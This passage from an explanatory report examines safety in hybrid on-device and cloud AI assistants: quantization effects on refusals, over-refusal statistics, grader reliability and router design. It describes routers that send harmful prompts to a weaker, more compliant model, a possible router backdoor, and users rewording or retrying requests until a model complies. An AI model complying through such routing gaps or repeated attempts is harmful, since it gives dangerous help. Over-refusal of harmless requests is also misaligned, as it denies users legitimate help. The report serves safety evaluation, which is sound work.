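On harmful requests, only two changes were significant after Kaya corrected for the number of tests, and they were in opposite directions (+6.2 for Qwen2.5-3B and −10.3 for Llama-3.2-3B). The compressed Llama was not better at spotting harm, because it also more often refused harmless requests written in the same disguised style. However, Kaya treats that comparison as exploratory.

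A phone running the 4-bit Llama and a server running the original would have disagreed on 67 of the 400 disguised requests, or 17%. The phone would have been stricter in 54 of those cases, the reverse of what Nakka and colleagues found.

Even smaller models are modestly less safe on average at 4 bits than at 16. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) gave 520 harmful requests to eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. After they corrected the automated grades with human labels, they found that the models complied with 28.0% of the requests at 16 bits and 30.6% at 4 bits. Individual models varied much more. By an automated count, four of the eight refused significantly less often at 4 bits and none refused significantly more often. The largest change was in SmolLM2-1.7B, whose refusal rate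 fell by 18.5 percentage points.

Over-refusal in the same eight models barely changed on average, from 18.6% to 19.1% of 250 harmless prompts, but it rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the largest losses, in tests of 51 combinations of model and number format. In ten of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points while a standard automatic score for text quality either improved or dropped by no more than about 2 points. The worst case was Llama-3.2-1B compressed with GPTQ, a method that uses sample text to choose the rounded values. When a language model graded the answers instead, the largest change in any combination was 57 points. With the same grader, refusals changed by no more than 3 points in any of the six models under Q4_K_M, another common format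 of about 4 bits. Kaya also found no significant shift with Q4_K_M.

The two studies conflict on Llama-3.2-3B with GPTQ. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's copy was 21 points lower than the original's, while the compliance rate of Kaya's copy was 5 points lower. The studies used different prompts and different copies, each with its own rounding error. The name of a compression method is therefore a poor guide to its effect on refusals.

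Compared with these results, the increases for Gemma-2B and Phi-2 in the phone study look ordinary. RedPajama-3B's increase is large but within the range Kadadekar reports. The newer work also shows that compression sometimes makes a model stricter, which weakens Nakka and colleagues' broader conclusion that models on the device are less safe than those on a server. None of these studies tested Apple's models or quantisation-aware training, so their numbers cannot be applied to Apple Intelligence.

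Compression can also make a server model's answer to one user depend more on what other users ask at the same time, because servers often process several requests together in a batch. Abbas and colleagues ran the same 520 requests in two orders, which changed the batches. With an 8-bit method that rounds the model's intermediate results as well as its weights, only 4% of SmolLM2-1.7B's answers stayed identical, and the model switched between refusing and not refusing on 35 requests. At 16 bits, 92% of the answers stayed identical, and it switched on one request.

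### Does a larger model refuse differently?

A clean test of model size would send the same requests to several uncompressed models from one family, all trained in the same way. Recent evidence of this kind is scarce. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites one such pair from Meta's own tests of Llama 3. The 70-billion-parameter model produced harmful content 5% of the time, and the 405-billion-parameter model 3% of the time. That is a small improvement for almost six times the size, and neither model would fit on a phone.

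Models small enough to fit on a phone can behave very differently even when they are similar in size. The largest model in the phone study is about 12% bigger than the smallest, yet the models' rates of harmful answers on the server ranged from 1% to 24%. In a study by Atil and colleagues, students judged between 49% and 61% of the answers from three 7-billion-parameter models to be harmful. Differences in training are the obvious explanation, and they could easily outweigh a moderate difference in size.

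A model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones. On one test set in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and answered 87% of the harmless ones, while Qwen3.5-9B refused 97% and answered 69%. Qwen3.5-9B is newer as well as larger, so the difference may not be due to size.

The same-family comparisons from 2026 mostly show how models of different sizes react to compression, which is a separate matter from how often they refuse in the first place. The pattern is irregular:

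| Family | Measure | Smaller models | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, two 4-bit methods (Kadadekar) | Fall in refusals | 1B: 62 and 68 points | 3B: 23 and 21 points |
| SmolLM2 (Abbas and colleagues) | Fall in refusals | 135M: 4.0 points; 360M: 9.8 points | 1.7B: 18.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 (Abbas and colleagues) | Fall in refusals | 0.5B: −1.0 points (a rise) | 1.5B: 0.8 points |

The larger Llama model kept more of its refusals, but the larger SmolLM2 models lost more of theirs. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) also reports 9% "safety erosion" in the 4-bit version of Mistral-7B, and concludes that parameter count alone does not guarantee that a model stays as safe after compression.

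The models' behaviour before compression explains part of the irregularity. Qwen2.5-1.5B initially refused 99.8% of the harmful requests, so few of its decisions can have been borderline enough for rounding to reverse. A smaller model that refuses firmly may therefore keep more of its refusals after compression than a larger one with many borderline decisions.

The sizes of a hybrid assistant's two models are not enough to predict which will be stricter. The server model probably has better knowledge and reasoning, but the vendor's training choices can make either model refuse more requests.

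### How far to trust the graders

All these studies use software to grade at least some of the answers. The simplest graders search for stock phrases such as apologies, while Llama Guard and WildGuard are language models built to classify unsafe content. Abbas and colleagues checked several automated graders against two human annotators on 90 answers to harmful requests (86 for WildGuard).

| Grader | Looks for | Share of cases it found | Share of its findings that were right |
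|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | Refusals | 33.3% | 68.2% |
| Corrected phrase list | Refusals | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | Harmful answers | 57.1% | 48.5% |
| WildGuard (7B) | Refusals | 95.2% | 83.3% |
| WildGuard (7B) | Harmful answers | 81.5% | 78.6% |

The graders would do better on ordinary answers, because the sample deliberately included many difficult ones. The first phrase list failed because one family of models wrote its apologies with a curly apostrophe that the list did not contain, and because the software checked only the first 200 characters of each answer, while some refusals began later.

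Even a perfect count of refusals would not measure harm, because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. Using the corrected phrase list, the software counted a 4.7-point fall in refusals at 4 bits. The researchers estimate that harmful answers account for 2.6 of those points, harmless answers that did not refuse for 1.0, and refusals that the software missed for 1.1. This estimate assumes that answers with the same automated grades are equally likely to be harmful at 16 and 4 bits, and the human sample was too small to test that.

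More capable graders can agree with one another more than they agree with people. Atil and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B to rank the harmfulness of answers to 984 prompts. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the three models' rankings scored 0.70 to 0.79 against one another, but only 0.53 to 0.60 against the students' rankings. The models also found less harm than the students did. Agreement between two graders is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Kadadekar's two graders agreed on 89.9% of answers, but no human checked their grades.

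Human labels are also imperfect. The two annotators in the study by Abbas and colleagues had an agreement score of only 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and they had to resolve their disagreements afterwards.

An imperfect grader can still give a fair comparison if it has the same error rates on both tiers. Suppose it catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If the true harmful rate is 20% for the server model and 30% for the device model, the measured rates will be 20% and 27.5%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5, but the device model still has the higher rate.

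A grader that makes different errors on each tier can distort the comparison. Suppose both models give harmful answers 20% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of the server model's fluent ones but only 60% of the device model's rambling ones. The measured rates will be 18% for the server and 12% for the device, so the device model will wrongly appear safer. Harmful answers from small models are prone to being missed because these models often ramble, repeat themselves or apologise before complying.

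The phone study used GPT-4 as its grader and reports no human check of the grades. If GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 3 more of every 100 harmless answers from the phone than from the server, that error could account for Gemma-2B's whole increase. A grading error large enough to explain RedPajama-3B's increase seems very unlikely, so the doubt about that result concerns the server version of the model.

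A practical remedy is for people to label the answers that the grader scored differently for the two versions, plus a sample of the rest, without knowing which version wrote which. Kaya did this for the stress test. The automated grader had marked 21% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers as harmful, while Kaya marked 38%, partly because a length limit cut off many replies just as they began to comply. Among the pairs that the grader had scored differently, Kaya found only the 4-bit version's answer harmful in 34 cases and only the original's in 9. The estimated increase in harmful answers rose from 6 points to 19, but the margin of error ran from 6 to 33, and Kaya was the only person labelling.

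## Routers that choose by difficulty, and requests worded for the more permissive model

A device model can only give a harmful answer to a request that reaches it, and the router decides which requests do. In most published designs, a router between a device and the cloud estimates how hard a request is, or how well the device model would handle it, and keeps the easy ones on the device. Apple has not explained how its software judges complexity, so these designs are the best public guide to how the decision can work.

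### Routing by the device model's confidence

In uncertainty-based routing, the choice depends on how confident the device model is in its own answer:

1. The device model answers the request.
2. The software calculates a confidence score for the answer.
3. It compares the score with a threshold that the operator set in advance.
4. If the score is high enough, the user gets the device model's answer. If not, the server model answers instead.

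The operator sets the threshold according to how many server requests it is willing to pay for. To send 30% of requests to the server, it scores a sample of requests and sets the threshold so that 30% of the scores fall below it.

*Confident or Seek Stronger* (Chuang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight ways to calculate the score, using eight small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and two larger models to fall back on. Some methods average the probabilities the model gave the tokens it wrote. Others ask the model to rate its own confidence, or collect five answers to the same question and measure how much their wording overlaps. Another trains a probe, a small network that uses the main model's internal state to predict whether the answer is right.

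The choice of method can change where a request goes. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. Their ordinary average is 0.73, but their geometric mean, which one of the methods uses, is 0.69. With a threshold of 0.7, a router that uses the ordinary average keeps the request on the device, while one that uses the geometric mean sends it to the server.

Probes and the geometric mean predicted correctness best, while the models' own ratings predicted it poorly. With a good method, one 4-billion-parameter model was almost as accurate as GPT-4o mini on the fifth of everyday reasoning questions where it was most confident. But small models were also confidently wrong, and a method that worked for a model on arithmetic could fail for the same model on common-sense questions.

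Chuang and colleagues used 14 datasets covering mathematics, common sense, conversation and general knowledge, and none of them consists of harmful requests. Their scores estimate how likely an answer is to be correct, but a correct answer can still be dangerous. A confident refusal also stays on the device, even if the server model would have answered, so this kind of router does not reliably correct over-refusal.

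Chuang and colleagues also found that the spread of confidence scores depends mainly on the model and the scoring method, and hardly at all on the dataset. They see this as an advantage, because an operator can set the threshold before seeing any requests of a new kind. Nobody has shown that the same is true of harmful requests, but if it is, a router that keeps 70% of all requests on the device would keep about 70% of the harmful ones too.

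### ConsRoute and the agreement between models

Waiting for the device model to finish its answer takes time, so *ConsRoute* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts, before any model answers, whether the device model's answer would match a stronger model's. The paper tests this with three Qwen3 models: one with 1.7 billion parameters on the device, one with 14 billion on a nearby "edge" server, and one with 32 billion in the cloud.

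To train the router, the researchers collected the models' answers to requests from RouterBench, a set of about 36,500. They used a reranker, a model normally used to sort search results by relevance, to score how close in meaning the device model's answer was to each of the other two. They averaged this score with a second signal. For questions with a known answer, this signal was 0 if the device model was wrong and the larger model was right, and 1 otherwise. For open questions, a large language model judged whether the two answers meant the same thing.

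When a new request arrives, the trained router works as follows:

1. The device model reads the request, followed by a fixed sentence about how consistent a small and a large model's answers to it would be.
2. A small network converts the device model's internal state into a predicted consistency score between 0 and 1.
3. The router finds the group of past requests that the new one most resembles, and looks up two thresholds for that group.
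4. Above the upper threshold, the device model answers. Between the two, the edge model answers. Below the lower one, the request goes to the cloud.

The thresholds are chosen to give the best balance of accuracy, delay and cost for each group. Qiao and colleagues report more than 95% of the cloud model's performance with nearly 40% less delay. Their tests covered general knowledge, school mathematics, programming and conversation, but not refusals or harmful requests.

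ConsRoute's measure compares the models' answers with each other, not with a safety policy, but it could still help with some safety differences. If the device model would comply with a request and the cloud model would refuse it, their answers differ in meaning, so a well-trained router should predict low consistency and send the request to the cloud. The router would in effect be predicting paired disagreement. It could also get a harmless request answered by sending it to the cloud when only the device model would refuse it.

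The measure cannot detect a failure that both models share. Two similar harmful answers score as consistent, as do two mistaken refusals, so the request stays on the device. The signal for questions with known answers is even more lenient, because it gives a full score when both models are wrong, even if their answers differ.

### Why an easy request can be risky

Difficulty is how likely a model is to answer badly, and risk is how much harm an answer could do. Comparing two long leases is difficult but rarely dangerous. A one-line request for dangerous instructions may use common words and need no reasoning, so a router that uses only difficulty can treat it as easy and leave it on the device.

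Papers on routing often use "risk" to refer to answer quality rather than harm. Qiao and colleagues call mathematical problems "more risky" than simple open-ended questions because they demand a high-quality answer. In *RACER* (2026), a method for "risk-aware" routing, the risk is that the router picks a model that answers incorrectly. A router can do well by either definition without recognising a harmful request. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) separates the two ideas and describes risk as a policy decision about what kind of failure is acceptable.

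Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, measured how far difficulty and risk can come apart. They gave five routers 50 plainly worded harmful prompts, along with simple tasks that a weaker model could handle. The table shows the share of each that went to the stronger model:

| Router | Harmful prompts | Simple mathematics | Simple code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (open) | 4% | 100% | 100% |
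| BERT classifier (open) | 8% | 98% | 100% |
| Language-model classifier (open) | 48% | 100% | 92% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Meta models | 69.3% | 70% | 32% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic models | 10% | 64% | 30% |

The figures show that a router can send a one-step sum to the stronger model and a harmful prompt to the weaker one, but they do not describe any phone, because these routers choose between cloud models. In the safety test of the matrix factorisation router, the weaker model, Mistral-7B, complied with all 50 plain harmful prompts, while GPT-4o complied with none. The router sent 48 of the 50 to Mistral-7B, compared with the roughly 25 expected from random routing.

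Since 69.3% of 50 prompts is not a whole number, the count behind this figure is unclear. The differences among the open routers are still large enough to matter.

The cause may lie in the training data. The open routers were trained partly on about 80,000 comparisons in which people chose the better of two chatbots' answers. Of the 48 harmful prompts sent to the weaker model, 45 closely resembled training examples, which Kassem and colleagues take as a sign of a possible backdoor, a hidden pattern planted in the data. A more ordinary explanation is that people who ask for something harmful may vote for the model that provides it, training the router to treat the more compliant model's answer as better. The study did not test either explanation.

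A router that keeps learning after release could learn the same behaviour. ConsRoute can adjust its thresholds based on whether earlier answers succeeded, and Qiao and colleagues suggest user feedback as a possible measure of success. But a user who wanted a harmful answer and got it is unlikely to report a failure.

### How routing changes the rate of harmful answers

Suppose the device model complies with 10% of harmful requests and the server model with 2%. The overall rate then depends on the share of harmful requests that the router keeps on the device. For 1,000 harmful requests, the results are:

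| Share kept on the device | Harmful answers from the device | Harmful answers from the server | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 2% |
| 70% | 70 | 6 | 7.6% |
| 95% | 95 | 1 | 9.6% |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 10% |

Each extra 10% of harmful requests kept on the device adds 0.8 percentage points to the overall rate. The rate depends on the share of harmful requests kept there, which can differ from the share of all requests. If a router keeps 70% of all traffic on the device but 95% of harmful requests, because they tend to look easy, the true rate is 9.6%. A vendor that knew only the 70% figure might expect 7.6%.

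The calculation assumes that the router's choices are unrelated to which requests each model gets wrong. If they are related, the result could be anywhere from zero to 12% when 70% of harmful requests stay on the device. It would be zero if the router sent every request to a model that refuses it, and 12% if every request that either model would answer went to a model that answers it.

Safety routing tries to reach the low end of that range by predicting the safest model for each request, but this is hard in practice. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, tested such a router on answers from 44 models to 393 harmful requests. They held back whole categories of harm from training because a safety router must handle requests unlike the ones it learned from.

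With two models to choose from, always using the one that looked safer in training gave harmful answers to 23.0% of requests on average. The router lowered this rate by only 0.7 points. In 91% of the two-model trials, it sent every test request to the model that the fixed choice would have used. The tests did not involve device models, but they suggest that a vendor with two models gains little from learning which is safer for each request, compared with sending every risky request to the one that is safer overall.

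### What a person can get from either tier

Routing offers less protection against someone who can reach both tiers. For that person, the relevant figure is either-tier compliance, the share of requests that at least one tier answers. With the same two models, it depends on how far their failures overlap:

| Overlap between the models' failures | Harmful requests that at least one tier answers |
|---|---|
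| The device model complies with everything the server model does | 10% |
| The failures are independent | 11.8% |
| The failures never coincide | 12% |

If the failures are independent, both models comply with 0.2% of the requests (10% of 2%). Adding 10% and 2% counts those requests twice, so the share that at least one model complies with is 12% minus 0.2%, or 11.8%. Real models' failures probably overlap more, because some requests are ambiguous or disguise their purpose well enough to mislead both.

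Either-tier compliance cannot be lower than the more permissive model's rate. In this example, it would be 10% even if the server model refused every harmful request. To reduce it below 10%, the vendor has to make the device model safer or control which requests can reach that model.

Access to both tiers helps users with harmless requests. If the device model wrongly refuses 10% of these requests and the server model 5%, a user who tries both will be refused by both at most 5% of the time, or 0.5% if the errors are independent.

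### Rewording requests and choosing a tier

Selective phrasing means wording a request so that the more permissive model answers it. People can do this by accident, since it is natural to reword a request after a refusal, perhaps adding the reason for asking. Because a difficulty router reacts to the wording, the new version may go to a different model. If it gets an answer, the user cannot tell whether the explanation helped or the request went to the other model.

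Other users may deliberately choose the device or cloud model, either by selecting it directly or by learning which kinds of task the router sends to each. This is often legitimate, as when the Shortcuts user chose Private Cloud Compute to describe screenshots.

Apple's developer forums contain examples of both rewording requests and switching models. The mail-app developer got round a problem by changing one word, and the developer with the song prompts got answers from the device model after the server model had refused. The requests were all harmless, and the people making them were trying to get round over-refusal or a missing feature. These cases show that either tactic can change the outcome in a real product, but not how often people use them to get harmful answers.

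Persistence alone can get a harmful answer from a model. In laboratory tests reported in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once. When it answered each request 10,000 times, with the wording unchanged, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

Few people would try 10,000 times, but far fewer attempts can still raise the risk substantially. If a model complies with a request 1% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 9.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. Repetition can therefore matter more than access to a second tier, which adds at most 2 percentage points in the earlier example. A vendor can count and limit repeated attempts on its servers, but it can't see attempts on a device model that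 runs offline unless the device records them.

### Checking for risk before difficulty

A router can avoid treating harmful requests as easy by checking for risk first. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, most commercial systems have a fixed rule that sends certain kinds of request to the strongest model, however easy they look. In 2025, the Bedrock router for Anthropic models sent only 10% of harmful prompts to the stronger model, so it seems to have had no such rule for them. It may not have needed one if the weaker model reliably refused those prompts, but the study did not report whether it did.

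Dahshan, Mamun and Debnath (2026), in *SWARM-LLM*, describe a system for small models on local devices that puts the safety check first:

1. A small classifier estimates the probability that the request is high-risk.
2. If the probability is above 0.7, the request goes to the cloud model, provided there is a connection and money left in the cloud budget.
3. Otherwise, a small model produces an uncertainty score for the request.
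4. If the uncertainty is low, a local model answers. If it is moderate, several local models answer and the system looks for agreement. If it is high, or the local models disagree, the request goes to the cloud.

The researchers tried this on a desktop computer running three small models, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in the cloud. They used 50 prompts: 20 easy questions, 20 hard ones and 10 that tested safety. The cloud model received 14 prompts (28%), made up of 8 of the 10 safety prompts and only 6 of the other 40.

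This small pilot measured where the prompts went, but the researchers did not grade the answers to the safety prompts for harm. The total of 8 may also include prompts that reached the cloud because they were difficult rather than because the classifier flagged them.

In the earlier example, suppose such a check catches 90% of harmful requests and sends them to the server model, which complies with 2%. The remaining 10% go through the difficulty router, which has an overall compliance rate of 7.6%. The combined rate is 90% of 2% plus 10% of 7.6%, or about 2.6%. The real figure might be higher, because the models may also be more likely to comply with the requests that the check misses.

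The check protects the device model only if every request must pass through it. If an app lets people skip the check by choosing the device model directly, they can still get answers to 11.8% of harmful requests by trying both models, assuming the two models fail independently. Checking those requests too lowers the figure to about 3%. Dahshan and colleagues also warn that attackers may try to manipulate the router.

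#### Privacy

Sending risky requests to a server moves some of the most sensitive messages off the device. Questions about drugs, abuse or self-harm can look risky to a classifier, and these are often the questions people most want to keep private. Many of the people affected would have done nothing wrong. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of harmless requests. Out of 10,000 requests, it sends 90 harmful and 495 harmless ones to the server, so about 85% of the flagged requests are harmless.

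Another problem with SWARM-LLM is that its risk score covers both personal data and harmful content. A high score sends the request to the cloud, even though one of the system's aims is to limit the exposure of sensitive data. A stronger model may handle a harmful request better, but a request containing personal data should stay on the device where possible. A router therefore needs separate scores for harm and privacy, and a rule for requests that score high on both.

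The cloud model received 28% of the prompts in the pilot but about 41% of the text, because the prompts sent to it were longer on average.

#### Delay and computing cost

SWARM-LLM averaged 5.08 seconds per request, compared with 4.47 seconds when everything went to the cloud and 1.05 seconds when everything stayed local. Dahshan and colleagues attribute the extra delay to trying the local models before the cloud. When the safety check flags a request, the system skips the local attempts, so the check can save time on risky requests, although it adds time to all the others.

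On a phone, the safety check also uses memory and power that the main model needs. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) estimates that a separate guard model, which checks the main model's answers, roughly doubles the resources needed. *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (2025) lists a smaller guard model, a version of Llama Guard 3 with about 1 billion parameters and 4-bit weights, which would take up about half a gigabyte. But smaller guard models may be less accurate. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 missed many harmful answers in the test by Abbas and colleagues.

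An option that takes fewer computing resources is to make the device model safer with soft prompts, which are short sequences of learned values placed before the user's text to steer the model. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* reports that they add less than 1% to memory use and less than 10% to computation. Soft prompts do not help the router choose which requests to send to the server, but they could lower the device model's own compliance rate, and either-tier compliance cannot be lower than that rate.

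#### Over-refusal and late detection

Sending requests flagged as risky to the server helps only if the server model handles them better without refusing too many harmless ones. In the 44-model comparison by Bhatti and Vaddina, the model with the lowest rate of harmful answers refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. If a classifier flags a harmless health question, a stricter server model could refuse it even though the device model would have answered.

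No classifier catches everything at the start, so *RADE* (2026) recommends that a router be able to pass a request to a stronger model even after an answer has begun. This works best if the user has not yet seen the answer. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that cannot hold back the start of its reply, because a tiny device model immediately shows the first four to eight words and a cloud model has to continue from there.

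If the opening is wrong, the cloud model corrects it openly, moves smoothly away from it or makes a joke of it, but by then the user has already read the first words. Cheng and colleagues report that no more than 8.4% of requests needed such a repair, but that figure covers false or incoherent openings, not harmful ones.

### Risky requests without a connection

A router that sends risky requests to the server needs a fallback for when the server is unreachable. It can refuse the request, hold it until the connection returns, give a limited answer, or let the device model answer as usual. With the earlier figures, letting the device model answer everything would raise the rate of harmful answers to 10%.

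SWARM-LLM's design is ambiguous about what happens when the cloud is unavailable. Under its algorithm, the system refuses or gives a safe local response, but under the description of its decision rule, it falls back on the local models' best effort, which could mean an ordinary answer from a weaker model. The difference also matters when there is a connection but the cloud budget has run out, because the algorithm treats both cases the same way.

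*Toward Super Agent System with Hybrid AI Routers* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an assistant that tries the device model first and works offline, but it describes no safety check. When Qiao and colleagues simulated a poor network, the ConsRoute router learned to keep more requests on the device to avoid delays. If that shift raised the share of harmful requests handled on the device from 70% to 95%, the rate of harmful answers would rise from 7.6% to 9.6%, even with the same models and requests.

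Refusing every flagged request is the simplest safe rule, but it can deny help to people who need it quickly. Dahshan and colleagues have factory workers and emergency teams in mind as users, and both may need urgent safety information where the connection is poor. A worker who asks what to do after a chemical splash could trigger the same classifier as someone who wants to misuse the chemical.

The fallback should therefore depend on why the classifier flagged the request. If the user wants dangerous instructions, the router can refuse or wait for the server. For first aid or a personal crisis, the device can show stored advice and emergency numbers without using a model. If the only obstacle is the missing connection, the device should tell the user, who may otherwise mistake the network problem for a safety refusal and reword an acceptable question.

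## Siri and ChatGPT: how users work out which model answered

When Siri refuses a request, users have few ways to tell whether the refusal came from the phone or a server. Apple lets users choose a model in the Shortcuts app, asks permission before using some outside services, and provides a log of requests that left the device. Its privacy page and user guide don't mention a label on the answer itself showing which model produced it.

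### What Apple tells users

The Shortcuts app lets users choose the model. Elsewhere, Apple chooses it, according to heise online's *iOS 26 allows selection of AI model in shortcuts*. On iOS 26, the app offered the device model, Private Cloud Compute or ChatGPT, and Apple told users that the device option needed no network connection. On iOS 27, Apple's own options are an on-device model, Cloud and Cloud Pro, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Makes the Shortcuts App Much Less Intimidating*. Both cloud options have daily limits.

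A user can give the same prompt to each model in Shortcuts and compare the answers. But the results may not apply to Siri, which can add its own instructions and personal data to a request. The same model could therefore answer a question in Shortcuts and refuse it in Siri.

Permission prompts appear when data goes to another company's servers. Christoffel (2026), in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*, reported one for Google Cloud in both iOS 27 and iOS 26. The prompt explains that Google's infrastructure will process the data and lets the user decline (Khaleej Times, *iOS 27 beta reveals new privacy feature for Apple Intelligence*, 2026). Cloud Pro is the only model that Apple's overview describes as running in Google's data centres, so a user who sees the prompt can guess which model will answer. But if one permission covers later requests, the user learns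 only that a feature can use Google's servers, not whether it did so for a particular answer.

Users have to enable a separate extension before Siri or Writing Tools can use ChatGPT, according to eWeek's *Apple Intelligence Cheat Sheet*, and Apple still lists the extension among the features available on iOS 27. When Apple announced the integration in 2024, it promised that Siri would ask before sending a question, document or photo to ChatGPT. People who log in with a ChatGPT account can also check whether ChatGPT handled a request by looking in ChatGPT itself, where the reviewer in MacStories' *I Have Many Questions About Apple’s Updated Foundation Models* could see the requests from Shortcuts.

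Users see these prompts when another company becomes involved, but Apple describes none for ordinary requests that pass from the device model to its own general server model.

Users can check a log that Apple's privacy page of 14 September 2026 calls the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report. It lists requests that Private Cloud Compute processed, including those from an Apple Watch, and requests to extensions such as ChatGPT. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, users open Privacy & Security in Settings, choose a period of 15 minutes or seven days, and export a file that any text reader can open. The default is 15 minutes, so a user who wants to investigate a refusal from the previous day must already have chosen seven days.

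An entry in the log is good evidence that a request left the phone, although Apple does not say in its description whether the entry names the server model. A missing entry is weaker evidence that the device model answered, because the user may have turned logging off or looked too late. Apple also warns that recent requests may be missing if Face ID or Touch ID is temporarily disabled. 9to5Mac staff who checked their reports found them all empty, which the site attributed either to their seldom using Apple Intelligence or to their devices having handled everything.

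The 2026 Siri often tells the user which apps it is searching, such as Messages or Mail, according to SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually*. Users can't tell from this which model answered, because the search runs on the device even if a server model then writes the answer.

Apple's explanations can also be out of date. The iOS 27 user guide still describes Private Cloud Compute as a system of Apple silicon servers, but according to Apple's 2026 overview, Cloud Pro runs on NVIDIA chips.

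### What organisations can turn off

An employer may want a guarantee that staff data stays on the device. In the forum thread *Apple Intelligence Management*, someone asked whether organisations could allow Apple Intelligence on the 2026 systems but block it from using the cloud or an outside provider such as ChatGPT. An Apple product manager replied that Apple provides no way to limit Apple Intelligence to on-device features. Organisations can instead turn off individual features that may use Private Cloud Compute or outside assistants, and restrict individual apps. Apple also promised more controls for Siri AI and Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about what the camera or screen shows.

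Apple's management settings include separate switches for Writing Tools, Image Playground, Genmoji and the connection to outside assistants. But a single feature can run on both the device and the server, as Writing Tools did in the tests by Dittmar and colleagues. An organisation that turns off Writing Tools to keep summaries off the server also loses proofreading, which ran on the device. Apple also moves features between the two, as it did with Genmoji, so an organisation that allowed a feature because it ran on the device has to check where it runs after each major update.

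Apps from other developers need the same attention. The developer in *Apple's PCC + Foundation Models* asked about cloud use for a security and compliance review when apps could not yet call the server model. Crosley writes in *Foundation Models on Private Cloud Compute* that an app on iOS 27 can switch to the server model with one line of code, and Apple says in *What’s new in iOS 27* that some small developers can use that model without a usage charge. An app that passed a company's review in 2025 could therefore start sending text to a server after an ordinary update.

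### Indirect signs

When an answer has no label, users often rely on clues. The clearest clue comes from turning on aeroplane mode. If the assistant still writes an answer, a model on the device must have produced it. However, this does not show which model answered the same question when the phone was connected, because losing the network may have changed where the router sent the question.

A failure offline is harder to interpret. Apple's sample shortcut fetches the current weather and then asks the device model for a funny summary. Without a connection, the weather step may fail even though the model could still run.

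Response time is a poor guide to which model answered. Engadget's *5 iPhone features you should be using after updating to iOS 27* describes the on-device model as the faster option in Shortcuts, so users may assume that a slow answer came from the server. But SlashGear's *iOS 27 Two Months Later* reports that the new Siri took many more seconds than the old one to turn on the lights, and that delay could come from either a server or extra processing on the phone. Network quality, server load and the age of the phone also affect response time.

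The models also differ in how much text they can handle. On iOS 26, the device model's limit was 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words, including the instructions and the answer. Crosley gives a limit of 32,000 tokens for the server model on iOS 27, about eight times as much. A summary of a 10,000-word report therefore suggests that the server model wrote it, unless the app split the report into pieces and summarised each one on the device. A length error is weaker evidence of which model was used, because both Apple models can fail on long inputs. When MacStories tried to process 43 unread articles in 2025, both failed and only ChatGPT succeeded.

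A correct answer about this morning's news may not identify a larger or newer model, because the assistant may have run a search. MacStories found that both of Apple's models on iOS 26 had an old knowledge cut-off. On iOS 27, Cloud Pro can search the web, and Apple's privacy page says that Siri and other features can also use web search when a request needs current information.

The models' style and abilities change with updates. In MacStories' 2025 test, only the cloud model could describe a photograph, which helped tell the models apart until Apple gave the device model image input.

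A refusal does not reliably show which model answered, though users who have read complaints about the device model may assume it did. Suppose each model receives half of all harmless requests, and the device model wrongly refuses 10% of those it receives and the server model 5%. Two-thirds of the refusals then come from the device model. A user who attributed every refusal to it would be wrong in one case out of three, and would also exaggerate the difference between the two models.

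### Asking the model what it is

Users can also ask the model what it is. When MacStories asked ChatGPT through Shortcuts in June 2025, it answered that it was GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023. The reviewer concluded that Shortcuts used that model. But Apple had announced a year earlier that the newer GPT-4o would power the integration, so the answer may well have been wrong.

A language model has no direct way to look up its own name. It learns about AI systems from its training text, most of which predates its release and discusses older models, so it can give an older model's name. Developers can train a model to state a particular name, or they can put the name in its instructions, but the answer is then only as accurate as that training or those instructions. If the software changes the model but not the instructions, the new model may give the old name.

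Even a truthful answer about which model responded may not identify the tier. Siri AI uses Gemini models but is separate from Google's Gemini assistant (Lovejoy, 2026, *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*). Apple built both its device and server models in collaboration with Google, so if Siri replied "Gemini", the user would still not know which of the two had answered.

### When ChatGPT switched models in September 2025

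ChatGPT users had a similar problem in September 2025, but no device model was involved. OpenAI was switching between models in the cloud.

In late September, ChatGPT users reported that replies to emotional or personal messages sounded different, even though they still had GPT-4o selected. Most were paying subscribers, and many valued GPT-4o for its warmth. OpenAI had removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 that August, then restored it for subscribers after protests. Some users examined the technical data behind their conversations and found references to an unlisted model called gpt-5-chat-safety.

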